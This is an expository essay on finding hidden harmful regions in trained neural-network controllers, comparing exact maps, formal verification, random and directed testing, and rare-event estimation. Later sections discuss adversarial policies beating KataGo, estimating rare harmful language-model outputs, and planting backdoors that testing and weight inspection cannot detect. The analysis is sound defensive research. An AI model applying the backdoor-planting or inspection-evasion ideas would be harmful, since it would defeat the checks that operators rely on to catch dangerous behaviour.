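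RF-ProVe can therefore miss harmful inputs in two ways, depending on what the engineer is looking for. An impure box may include a harmful region when the boxes are supposed to contain safe inputs, and boxes that are supposed to contain unsafe inputs may leave some out. In the 2026 survey's comparison, RF-ProVe's boxes covered about 90% of the unsafe preimage on one control task, with an error of 0.3%. That is useful to an engineer who wants to know where a policy mostly fails, perhaps to retrain it there, but her results would not include a small harmful region in the part the boxes left uncovered.

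## The view that searching for failures and estimating their rate is enough

An operator who can accept a small risk needs to know how often a policy will fail in use and what each failure will cost, but doesn't need proof that the policy has no harmful regions. The expected harm per year is the number of decisions per year multiplied by the chance of failure at each decision and by the cost of a failure. If the grid agent, which makes 35,040 decisions a year, failed once in a billion decisions at a cost of €10 million each time, the expected harm would be about €350 a year, and few operators would pay for an exact map to remove it.

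Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, make a similar argument about networks that recognise objects in the path of a self-driving car. Such a network will almost certainly make some mistakes and is probably too large to verify. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell, and an estimated failure rate helps with that decision in a way that a verdict of "not verified" doesn't.

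A tester who runs the agent in a simulator can also define failure by its outcome, such as a voltage outside the permitted band, instead of by the output that caused it. The test then covers whole sequences of decisions, and the tester doesn't have to guess which strategy might lead to the failure. This partly addresses the Oldenburg group's worry about unknown unknowns. One method that Mazouni and colleagues review treats both the policy and the simulator as black boxes, so it should work just as well on networks with curved activation functions, which exact trees can't represent.

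### What random tests can establish

If an agent fails each test with probability p, then it passes all N independent tests with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For the example network with uniformly distributed readings, p is 0.0005, so the probability of missing the harmful region is 61% with a thousand tests, as given earlier, and about 0.7% with ten thousand.

The same formula, which also underlies ε-ProVe's guarantee, gives an upper limit on the failure rate when every test passes. The tester finds the failure rate p at which N tests would all pass only 5% of the time, so that (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05. For small p the left side is close to e^(−Np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so p is about 3/N. She can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/N. After a thousand clean tests of the example network, the limit would be 0.3%, compared with a true rate of 0.05%.

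The limit holds for any network with any number of inputs, so random testing works on systems of any size. But with several inputs, random tests can land extremely rarely in a region that is fairly wide along each one. Suppose a policy has six inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and behaves harmfully inside a box with sides of 0.05. The box fills 0.05⁶ of the space, or about 1.6 parts in 100 million. A million uniform tests miss it with probability about 98%, and a 95% chance of hitting it takes about 190 million tests.

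Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, consider a car company for which a single accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. They say the company would have to drive at least that far to be reasonably confident that the car is worth releasing. This is optimistic, because 100 million miles without a crash give only 63% confidence that the crash rate is below one per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, the company would need 300 million such miles.

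### Learning where an agent fails

Uesato and colleagues therefore test the agent mainly in situations where it is likely to fail. A good agent fails so rarely that there are hardly any examples from which to learn what those situations are. But earlier versions of the same agent, from before it finished training, fail much more often. The method uses them in three steps:

1. During training, the program records the starting conditions of each episode, whether the agent failed, and how far training had progressed.
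2. A second network learns from these records to predict the probability of failure from given starting conditions.
3. To test the finished agent, the program draws many random starting conditions, picks the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and runs the agent from there. It repeats this until the agent fails.

They tried this on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and on a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The table gives the number of episodes each kind of testing needed. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents, and "estimate the rate" means getting within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence.

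| Task | Random tests | Directed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Car: find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Car: estimate the rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: estimate the rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Training the humanoid took fewer than 300,000 episodes, and a reliable estimate from random tests would have taken more. Finding one failure of the humanoid took 77 hours of simulation time with random tests and 76 minutes with directed tests, including 70 minutes to train the predictor. Random tests were also poor at comparing agents, because 36 of the 50 versions of the humanoid never failed in them and so could not be ranked. The version selected using directed tests was more than three times as reliable.

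The speed-up depends on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its earlier versions, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. A harmful strategy that emerged late in training, in situations the agent rarely met, might not appear in the records. They also tried a simpler method with a similar weakness, which reruns the starting conditions that led to failures in training. It found no failures for one of the five humanoids, which had learned to cope with those conditions but still failed from others.

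*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) also trains a predictor on failures from training, but uses it to construct new tests. In the parking task, a test specifies where the car starts, which way it faces, which spaces are occupied and which one is the target. The program, Indago, works out which of these details most affect the predicted chance of failure and changes them, for instance by moving a parked car. It runs the agent only on the most promising tests. Over three tasks, Indago found 50% more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues, and the failures were on average 78% more diverse. Diversity is useful for repairs because an engineer learns little from further variants of the same crash.

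Biagiola and Tonella's "surrogate model" predicts whether the agent will fail, not which action it will choose. A wrong prediction may waste a test or leave a failure undiscovered, but it can't produce a false alarm, because every reported failure comes from running the real agent.

### From biased tests to a failure rate

Directed tests fail far more often than the agent would in use, so their raw failure rate is much too high. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by *importance sampling*, which gives less weight to failures in situations that the tests over-represent. The estimate is

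(1/N) Σᵢ cᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where cᵢ is 1 if test i fails and 0 otherwise, p(x) is how likely the situation x is in use, and q(x) is how likely it is in the tests.

Suppose readings in use are uniformly distributed, and a tester of the example network draws half her readings from between 0.700 and 0.701 and half from the whole interval. Readings in the narrow range then come up 500.5 times as often as in use, so she counts each failure there as 1/500.5 of a failure. In 1,000 tests she gets about 250 failures, and her estimate is 250/(500.5 × 1,000), or 0.0005, the true rate. The estimate's typical error is about 5%, and she would need about 670,000 uniformly drawn readings to match that accuracy.

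Suppose instead that she is wrong about where the harmful region is and draws half her readings from between 0.300 and 0.301. Her 1,000 tests then miss the region with probability 78%, compared with 61% for uniform tests. If they miss, her estimate is zero, and if they hit, it is at least 0.002, which is four times the true rate. The estimate is unbiased, since its average over many attempts equals the true rate, but most testers who used it would conclude that the network never fails.

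Because she draws half of the readings from the whole interval, she never needs more than about twice as many tests as a purely random tester. Uesato and colleagues suggest a similar precaution, running random and directed tests side by side. Their program also avoids concentrating too heavily on the most dangerous situations by testing each situation in proportion to the square root of its predicted failure probability. A situation with a 4% predicted probability therefore gets twice as many tests as an equally common one with 1%. This gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are right.

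### Approaching a rare failure in stages

Webb and colleagues use *multi-level splitting*, which needs no records from training. It breaks a rare event into a series of fairly common ones and requires a score that shows how close each input is to causing a failure.

A variant of the example network has the output 4000 · |x − 0.7005| − 1. Its harmful region is the same, but its output keeps rising on both sides instead of levelling off at 1. The program draws 10,000 uniform readings and keeps the 10% with the lowest outputs, which lie within about 0.05 of 0.7005. It copies these to get back to 10,000 and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that would take a reading outside the interval covered by the readings it kept. Then it keeps the lowest 10% again. After three rounds, all the readings lie in an interval about 0.001 wide, and half of them are harmful. The estimated failure rate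 is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005. If the harmful region were a million times narrower, the program would need ten rounds instead of four.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already settled whether each of 500 properties of the network could be violated, and found that 172 could. Splitting found violations of all 172, whereas random sampling missed eight, even with ten billion inputs per property. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for random sampling. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where each estimate took five to fifteen minutes.

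For the other 328 properties, splitting correctly returned zero. But the program returns zero whenever its running estimate falls below a preset threshold, so only the formal proofs established that these properties always held.

Splitting doesn't work on the original example network. The output is exactly 1 for 99.9% of readings, so only about ten of the first 10,000 readings lie in the dip. The lowest 10% therefore has to include readings from the flat part, where every output is 1. This sets the threshold at 1, so every reading passes and the second round starts from the same position as the first. The theory behind the method excludes this case by assuming that scores don't tie in this way. A search that follows the slope of the output would also get stuck, because the slope is zero almost everywhere. Computing sound bounds doesn't require a slope, and it found this harmful region after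 ten splits.

### Opponents that beat strong Go programs

In a game, a tester can direct the search for failures by training a second agent to beat the one being tested. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that learned by playing against KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The opponent gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group. This opponent can win even when KataGo's search makes ten million visits to possible positions before each move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

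This is good evidence that directed search can find failures that ordinary play doesn't reveal. KataGo had become superhuman by playing an enormous number of games against itself, the method that inspired the Oldenburg group. An exact map of its network would not have been enough to predict these losses either, because KataGo also searches through possible continuations when choosing its moves.

KataGo's developers then added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of its games against a version from December 2023. The developers added positions from that attacker too, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the version of May 2024, with KataGo using 65,536 visits per move. These win rates are lower than the original attacker's, so the extra training helped, but it didn't remove the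 weakness. The attacks also show how much a visit probability can depend on the opponent. Ordinary players had hardly ever exploited the weakness, but an opponent who knows about it can steer the game into positions that expose it.

### Rare outputs of language models

The case for estimation is strong for language models, because they are far too large to map and answer so many queries that even very rare failures will occur. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and scores every possible next token. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a small model, with one to four layers, would give a particular token the highest score on random inputs. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They had measured these probabilities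 with 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, with *activation extrapolation*, which does not. Activation extrapolation records the network's internal values on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often values drawn from that distribution would produce the token. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both were more accurate than random sampling.

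The comparison may overstate how well importance sampling works. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gives exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no input that produces them. Wu and Hilton's best extrapolation method tends to overestimate instead. Parulekar and Liu developed a version of splitting that works on the network's internal values, and it was less biased overall. The extrapolation method still did better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, as a safety engineer probably would.

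In principle, extrapolation can estimate the probability of an output that a search would miss. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, so an estimate based on search would be zero. But the outputs behave as if they were random, so the probability that an input gives the chosen output is easy to estimate at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

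*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for feedforward ReLU networks. The method starts from the input distribution and calculates approximate means, variances and similar quantities for each layer in turn, without running any inputs through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it outperformed random sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, and its advantage was larger for rarer events. However, these networks had random weights, and training might produce irregularities that the approximation misses.

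In the example network, such an irregularity makes a normal approximation badly wrong. For uniform readings, the network's output has a mean of 0.999 and a standard deviation of about 0.037. A normal distribution with these values would put the chance of a negative output below 10⁻¹⁶⁰, but the true chance is 0.0005. Wu and Hilton included a simple method of this kind as a baseline, and it did little better than guessing the same probability for every token. More detailed approximations can do better, but they must still capture the dip.

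Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how the risk grows with the number of queries. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a query it almost always refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They measure this chance for each test query and extrapolate from the ten highest values. For example, if the worst query in 100 has a chance of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴, their formula predicts 10⁻² for the worst in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000, halving the exponent each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

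Of the forecasts that extrapolated misuse risk from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That accuracy is useful to a company deciding whether to release a model. But the method relies on near misses, and a policy that always takes the same action on the same input has none. On the example network, the chance of failure is exactly 0 at most readings and exactly 1 at the rest, so a small test set that missed the harmful region would give the formula nothing to extrapolate from.

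Most of this work is recent. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal values to make harmful answers more likely, then corrects the estimate with importance sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) concentrates on promising unfinished answers, much as splitting does, and needs no extra training. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy". Parulekar and Liu caution that their evidence comes only from small models and random tokens, and that some internal values their method counts as failures may not correspond to any real text.

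### When the inputs change or the search finds nothing

An estimated failure rate applies only to the distribution of inputs used to estimate it. Jones and colleagues, for instance, assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. An engineer can relax this assumption if she can bound how much the distribution will change. If no input becomes more than k times as likely as in the tests, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of k. With k = 1,000, a rate of one in a billion becomes at most one in a million. She may be able to justify such a bound for a change of season or an ageing sensor, but hardly for an attacker who can choose the inputs.

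Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the failure rate over a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input that could occur in use. A harmful region would then have a positive probability, but it might be extremely small, and detecting it would require much better estimation methods than exist now. Detection would be even harder if someone had designed the failure to avoid it.

A search that finds no failures does not by itself guarantee a limit on the failure rate, because it may have looked in the wrong places. Suppose a tester runs N tests, drawing half at random from the distribution in use and letting a search program choose the other half, and none of them fails. Only the N/2 random tests support a guaranteed limit. By the 3/N rule, that limit is 6/N, twice what the tester would have got by drawing all N tests at random.

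## Whether trained policies hide harmful regions that testing misses

An operator can take reassurance from a search that finds no failures only if trained policies seldom contain failures that searches miss. The Oldenburg group's third premise is that training may leave a policy with harmful strategies for inputs the agent rarely meets. Convincing evidence for this would need a policy from ordinary training, behaviour that would do damage, and a fair amount of testing that missed it. The kind of testing also matters, since a directed search may find within minutes a failure that a million random runs missed.

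### What exact maps of trained agents have turned up

Logemann and Veith's map of the car in the valley covers every permitted position and velocity, so it can't have missed a region. The run they plot starts in region 40, passes through regions 2 and 26 and ends in region 19, which suggests that the car never entered many of the map's regions. They point out no harmful behaviour in any of these, but they also didn't declare any output unsafe, and the worst possible outcome in this task is that the car fails to reach its goal.

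Engelhardt and colleagues saw the odd acceleration in another network, trained on a version of the same task. It is a natural example of strange behaviour on unvisited inputs, so it supports a mild form of the third premise. The acceleration did no harm because the car never reached those inputs. Finding it didn't require an exact map, since a plot of the network's actions is enough when there are only two input variables.

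Logemann's thesis provides the most direct test of the group's worry. He mapped an attacker agent to show that one can rule out unknown unknown strategies. The finding was negative and covers one small network. It suggests that the method can determine whether a policy has hidden strategies, but it is not an example of one that testing had missed.

The University of Oldenburg describes a later case with a similar outcome. Industry partners told the group about a street in Vienna where many residents charge their electric cars at about the same time after work, which strains the grid. The attacking agent soon learned to exploit this pattern, and the operator agent had to develop a counter-strategy. After several rounds, the researchers looked at the decision tree and, in Veith's words, "could see that the strategy indeed made sense", but nobody reports that the tree exposed anything dangerous.

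The group's most realistic published map, for the solar inverter, can't settle the question. Logemann and Veith report no harmful strategy in either of the map's two regions, but the map covers only the box spanned by the observations, which leaves out the rarely met inputs that the group's argument is about. Without a controller, the same simulated grid at one point breaks its voltage limits of 0.8 and 1.2, and a bus loses power altogether. The map doesn't show what the agent would do in that situation.

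The inverter's policy is also close to a constant. Over the plotted day and a half, its reactive-power setting moves only between about 0.735 and 0.743 megavars, or roughly 1%, and its active-power setting changes by less than 0.02%. Logemann and Veith call the agent "very simple" and say their methods need to be tried on larger observation spaces. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* adds exact trees for controllers of a simulated racing car, a cart-pole and another car in the valley, but the benefit it reports is faster verification.

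Finding no hidden harmful regions in these maps is weak evidence that such regions are rare. Even if researchers had drawn five policies at random from all trained controllers, mapped each over all its permitted inputs, and found nothing, the share of controllers with a hidden harmful region could still be as high as 45%. At that share, the chance of finding none in five policies is (1 − 0.45)⁵, or about 5%. The real sample gives weaker evidence, because the researchers chose networks small enough to map and left out most of the inverter's inputs.

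### Aircraft collision avoidance

Verification programs have examined larger networks than anyone has mapped by hand. The best-known of these networks are for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looks up the advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large for most certified aircraft computers. Engineers therefore trained 45 networks to imitate the table, and together these fit in less than 3 megabytes.

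*Reluplex* (2017) describes how Katz and colleagues used their verification tool, also called Reluplex, to check ten properties of these networks. They argue that earlier certification work, which used 1.5 million simulated encounters, could not prove that a continuous network has no faults. That is logically correct. Even if every encounter had gone well, the 3/N rule would only have put the failure rate below about two in a million for encounters of that kind.

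Two of the ten properties forbid the networks from advising "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Both held for all 42 networks tested. Four other properties, each checked on a single network, also held. Another held for 41 networks, but the program ran out of time on the remaining four. It also ran out of time on a property that forbids strong turns when the two aircraft are far apart in altitude.

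Violations of the other two properties were less serious than they sound. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Of 36 networks, 35 violated it. The engineers who had defined these violations as unsafe later decided that they were acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice.

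The last violation was a genuine fault. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was "weak left", one network could contradict the table by recommending something other than "weak left" or "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues planned to remove the fault by retraining. But simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, so verification had not found something that tests had missed. A counterexample is also just one input, so it doesn't show how large the faulty region is or how often an aircraft would enter it.

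They also tested how far five arbitrary inputs could change before the advice changed. For three inputs, the advice stayed the same throughout the largest neighbourhood tested, which was 0.1 in each direction. For the other two, it changed somewhere between 0.025 and 0.05. Any policy that gives more than one kind of advice has inputs close to a border between two kinds, so this isn't necessarily a fault.

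### Disagreement with a known table

Researchers can check aircraft networks against a table of correct answers. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compared networks with tables at every grid point for simplified, open-source collision avoidance systems. Their best networks gave the right advice for at least 97% of the entries. The researchers store the remaining entries in a small table that overrides the network, and they call the combination a Safety Net.

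At an error rate of 3%, a random sample of 100 grid points has about a 95% chance of including at least one error, so these errors are easy to find. An earlier study that Christensen and colleagues discuss checked continuous boxes between the grid values, which could in principle detect a narrow dip. Its two best networks agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%, but the study covered only one fixed pair of speeds and one value of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

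The network can disagree with the table without making a mistake in flight. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) presents two simulated encounters in which the network did better than the table and the aircraft avoided a near mid-air collision. In one, the network alerted the aircraft seven seconds before the table would have, and in the other it chose a different turning direction. Two chosen examples don't prove that the network is safer overall, but they show that counting disagreements as errors is an unreliable measure of harm.

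A comparison at grid points does not guarantee anything about the inputs in between. If an engineer built a Safety Net for the example network using readings 0.001 apart, she would find no errors and store nothing. The network with its Safety Net would be correct at every grid point but would still disconnect the generator at 0.7005.

She could close the gap by rounding every reading to the nearest thousandth before it reaches the network. A reading of 0.7005 would then become 0.700 or 0.701, and the generator would stay connected. The network would receive only 1,001 different inputs, so testing all of them would amount to a proof. But ten voltages with a hundred steps each would give 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to test.

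Complete methods have also found aircraft networks to be safe. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian (2019) reports safety proofs for separate networks that give horizontal and vertical advice, assuming the aircraft's movements stay within set bounds. With looser bounds, potentially unsafe encounters appeared. Whether a region of the same network is harmful can thus depend on how sharply the aircraft may turn or climb.

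Exact enumeration is possible for the smallest of these networks. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues lists a method by Matoba and Fleuret (2020) that computes the exact set of inputs leading to a given output. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) gives results for nine vertical-advice networks with 21 hidden neurons each. The exact set of inputs for which one particular piece of advice scores highest consisted of 131 polytopes on average, compared with 12 for an inner bound. The comparison covers the number of polytopes and the computing time, but does not establish whether any of the polytopes contained unexpected behaviour.

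All these aircraft networks learned from a table that covers the whole grid, including encounters that almost never happen. The Oldenburg agents learned by trial and error, which provides data only from the situations an agent meets. The aircraft results therefore provide little evidence about strategies left over in neglected inputs, because the training neglected no large part of the input space.

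### How small a natural violation can be

Robot navigation is closer to the case that worries the Oldenburg group, and researchers have measured the size of harmful regions there. Marzari and colleagues trained robots to reach targets among obstacles using 22 inputs, made up of distance readings and the target's position. Their method, ε-retrain, draws a small box around the state just before each collision and later restarts some training episodes from inside these boxes. After training, they chose three of the boxes and used a verification tool to calculate the share of each box in which the trained policy would still move the robot into a collision.

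The table gives results for four standard training methods without the restarts. PPO and TRPO are common reinforcement learning algorithms, and the versions "with constraint" also adjust a penalty to keep collisions below a limit.

| Training method | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.012% | 0.017% | 0.59% |
| TRPO | 0.015% | 0.69% | 0.8% |
| PPO with constraint | 0.013% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
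| TRPO with constraint | 0.00005% | 0.012% | 0.58% |

Some of these shares are so small that extensive testing could miss the violations. A tester needs about 500 random inputs from a box to have a 95% chance of hitting a violation that fills 0.59% of it. The number rises to about 25,000 for a violation that fills 0.012% and about six million for one that fills 0.00005%. Restarting from the boxes lowered ten of the twelve figures, one of them to zero, and raised the other two.

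The figures are averages over all training runs, so a typical policy may be quite different. With 50 runs, an average of 0.00005% could come from 49 policies with no violations and one whose violations fill 0.0025% of the box. Marzari and colleagues also describe the shares as probabilities of colliding in the area. This is right only if all states in a box are equally likely, which is doubtful for a robot whose movements determine what it sees next.

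These violations were small, but the researchers knew where to look because robots had crashed there during training. If each input runs from 0 to 1, a box with sides of 0.05 in 22 dimensions fills about 10⁻²⁹ of the input space, and a tester who drew inputs uniformly would practically never land in it. A robot driving among obstacles gets there easily. The navigation results therefore show that a region's share of the input space is an unreliable guide to whether testing will find it.

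Marzari and colleagues also put two of the policies on a real robot and tested them in awkward situations, some with part of the laser sensor covered. As they expected, the policy without restarts preferred a straight path into an obstacle over a longer, safer one. A few tests chosen by people who understood this weakness were enough to expose it.

### Failures that escape random tests but not directed ones

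There is good evidence that trained networks have failures that random tests are likely to miss. The simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested and the Go program KataGo both had such failures.

The smallest violations that nobody planted are probably eight in the collision predictor of Webb and colleagues. Random sampling missed them even with ten billion inputs for each property, so by the 3/N rule, each probably makes up less than three ten-billionths of the inputs. The network doesn't choose actions, so it is not quite a policy, but it is the same kind of function.

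A directed search succeeded in all these cases. Splitting found all 172 violations in the collision predictor. Verification had already identified every violated property, so the comparison would have revealed any that splitting missed. If the 172 were a random sample of natural violations, we could be 95% confident that splitting misses at most 1.7% of such violations. But they all come from a single network with six inputs, so the miss rate for other networks could be much higher.

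Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, used verification to identify policies that might make a robot collide or drive in endless loops, and confirmed on a real robot that these policies were flawed. They report that verification did better than gradient-based attacks. Eliyahu and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, applied the verification platform whiRL to learned controllers for internet traffic, video streaming and job scheduling. They proved that the controllers met some basic requirements and found specific scenarios in which they failed to meet others.

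The literature includes only failures that someone found, so it would look much the same if some policies contained harmful regions that every available search missed. More experiments like the one on the 172 properties would help, with complete verification and several kinds of search applied to the same trained policies. The third premise is currently well supported if "testing" means random runs, but only modestly supported if it includes a competent directed search.

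### Regions that somebody put there

Researchers can be sure that a hidden region exists if they plant it themselves. SoundnessBench is a collection of networks for checking whether verification programs are correct. Its makers planted counterexamples in the networks and tried to hide them from the usual attacks. When a program reports that a difficult network is safe and no one has found a counterexample, it is hard to tell whether the result is right. If the program reports that a SoundnessBench network is safe despite a planted counterexample, the program has a bug.

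This method exposed bugs in established verification programs. The bugs weaken the case for complete methods a little, because a proof is only as trustworthy as the program that produced it. *Reluplex* says that its tool uses rounded arithmetic, and that its safeguards against rounding errors increase confidence in the results without guaranteeing them. The solver that removes branches from an exact tree may have the same problem.

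SoundnessBench also shows that a trainer can deliberately give a network a region that resists directed search. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved much stronger results in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, a dishonest trainer hired to produce a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, can plant behaviour in it that testing will miss. No efficient tester running the network could find even one input on which it differs from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" here excludes methods whose running time grows extremely fast with the size of the problem.

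The client could still examine the weights, as the Oldenburg group wants to do. But Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, under further assumptions, that for certain kinds of network whose training leaves some weights random, no efficient method can tell the altered network from an honestly trained one, even by examining the weights.

An exact map of such a network would still contain the planted behaviour, because the map and the network represent the same function. So unless the cryptographic assumption is false, nobody can efficiently both compute the map and recognise the planted behaviour in it.

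The theorems describe what a dishonest trainer could do, but they are not evidence that anyone has done it to a grid controller. The proof about weights covers only certain kinds of network. However, a policy that picks one of a few actions is mathematically a classifier, so there is no obvious reason the result about running the network wouldn't apply to it.

### How natural and planted regions differ

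A natural failure usually has near misses around it. Splitting relies on these near misses, and its success on the 172 properties suggests that the network's output declined gradually on the way to each violation. Earlier versions of an agent can also show signs of a failure, as they did with the humanoid. Someone who plants a harmful region can try to remove these signs.

In this respect the example network resembles a planted case, because its output is flat right up to the dip. The dip requires three neurons to switch on almost together, with very large weights that cancel exactly. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce that. Splitting easily found the harmful region in the variant whose output rises steadily on both sides of it, and that variant is probably a better model of a natural fault.

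Training corrects a network only on the inputs used in training. On other inputs, the output is whatever the fitted pieces give, and a wrong piece may well be wrong over a wide area, like the odd region that Engelhardt and colleagues saw in their plot. Many natural hidden regions may therefore be large, and hidden only because the agent rarely reaches them. A tester can look for these by drawing inputs from outside the usual range, as long as she can tell which are physically possible. But the eight violations in the collision predictor were tiny, so testers should not rely on this too much. Those violations may be places where the output only just crosses the limit.

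When a person has planted the harmful region, the probability of visiting it in ordinary operation also does not predict how often the policy will fail, however many tests went into the estimate. An agent may take thousands of years to reach a natural region by chance, but someone who knows the input that triggers a planted failure, and can influence the sensor readings, can cause it on the first day.

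The best defence may also differ between planted and natural faults. A small policy fitted only to states that the agent visits would probably not copy a planted response that none of those states triggers, so an operator could remove the behaviour without finding it. An operator who trains her own agent, as the Oldenburg group does, mainly has to worry about natural faults, and directed search has a good record so far of finding those. That record is much less reassuring for an operator who buys a finished controller from a supplier she doesn't trust.

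## How the cost of an exact map grows with the network

An operator who buys a controller from a supplier she distrusts has the best reason to want an exact map. Whether she can get one depends on the network's size and, even more, on its number of inputs.

### Two hardness results

The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues cites two worst-case results. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network has any permitted input with an unsafe output. In 2023, Marzari and other co-authors showed that it is #P-hard to enumerate all such inputs exactly.

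NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, where the task is to find the number of solutions.

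A puzzle about switches shows where the difficulty comes from. Each of three switches, A, B and C, is on (1) or off (0). At least one of A and B must be on, and B and C must not both be on. The following network takes the three settings as inputs between 0 and 1:

f(a, b, c) = −r(1 − a − b) − r(b + c − 1) − t(a) − t(b) − t(c), with t(x) = x − 2r(x − 0.5).

The first term is negative if A and B are both off, and the second is negative if B and C are both on. The function t is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so it rules out switches that are partly on. The output is therefore zero at exactly the settings that solve the puzzle, and negative everywhere else. If an engineer classifies an output of zero as unsafe, the puzzle's four solutions are the network's four unsafe inputs.

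The same construction turns any puzzle of this kind into a network with one hidden layer. With two switches per rule, a computer can quickly find a solution when there is one, but counting all the solutions is #P-hard. With three, even finding one solution is NP-hard. A hundred switches have about 10³⁰ possible settings.

The first result applies to every complete verification method, including those that compute bounds and split. In the worst case, the number of splits these methods need grows exponentially with the network's size. Exact maps have the same problem, because anyone with the map can answer the yes-or-no question by checking each region in turn. If every network had a small map that a computer could find quickly, the computer could also answer the NP-hard question quickly.

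Both results concern the hardest networks of a given size, so they do not give the time needed for a particular trained policy. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce a network that encodes a hard puzzle, but a supplier who wanted to frustrate an inspection could build such a puzzle in.

### How many regions a network can have

The size of an exact map is the number of its linear regions. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron contributes one flat boundary, and n boundaries divide a space with d dimensions into at most

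C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the example network, with three neurons and one input, this gives 1 + 3 = 4, the number of rows in its map.

A second layer can cut each of these regions again, so multiplying the limits for each layer gives an upper limit on the total number of regions. The table applies this to a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

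| Inputs | Most regions after the first layer | Most regions after the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 1,089 |
| 2 | 529 | 279,841 |
| 4 | 41,449 | 1.7 billion |
| 10 | 108 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |

The 64 neurons have 1.8 × 10¹⁹ on/off patterns, but with few inputs nearly all of them are impossible, which is why pruning helps so much on small control tasks. The solar inverter's agent observes ten voltages, and with ten inputs the limit on how many patterns can occur is only about 1,600 times lower than the total.

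Chang and colleagues use the same product to show that the size of their trees grows only polynomially with the width of the hidden layers, if the numbers of inputs, hidden layers and actions stay fixed. They call their algorithm the first computationally practical one of its kind. But their upper limit on tree size grows with the width raised to the power of the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers. For a network with two hidden layers, doubling the width multiplies the limit by 16 if there are two inputs, by 256 if there are four, and by about a million if there are ten. Each extra action also doubles the limit.

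Depth can add regions by folding the input. Consider a layer of two neurons that computes

g(x) = 2r(x) − 4r(x − 0.5).

As x goes from 0 to 1, g rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 in two straight pieces. Feeding its output into a second copy of the layer gives a function that rises and falls twice, in four pieces. Ten copies in a row have 20 neurons and give 1,024 pieces, whereas a single layer of 20 neurons would give at most 21.

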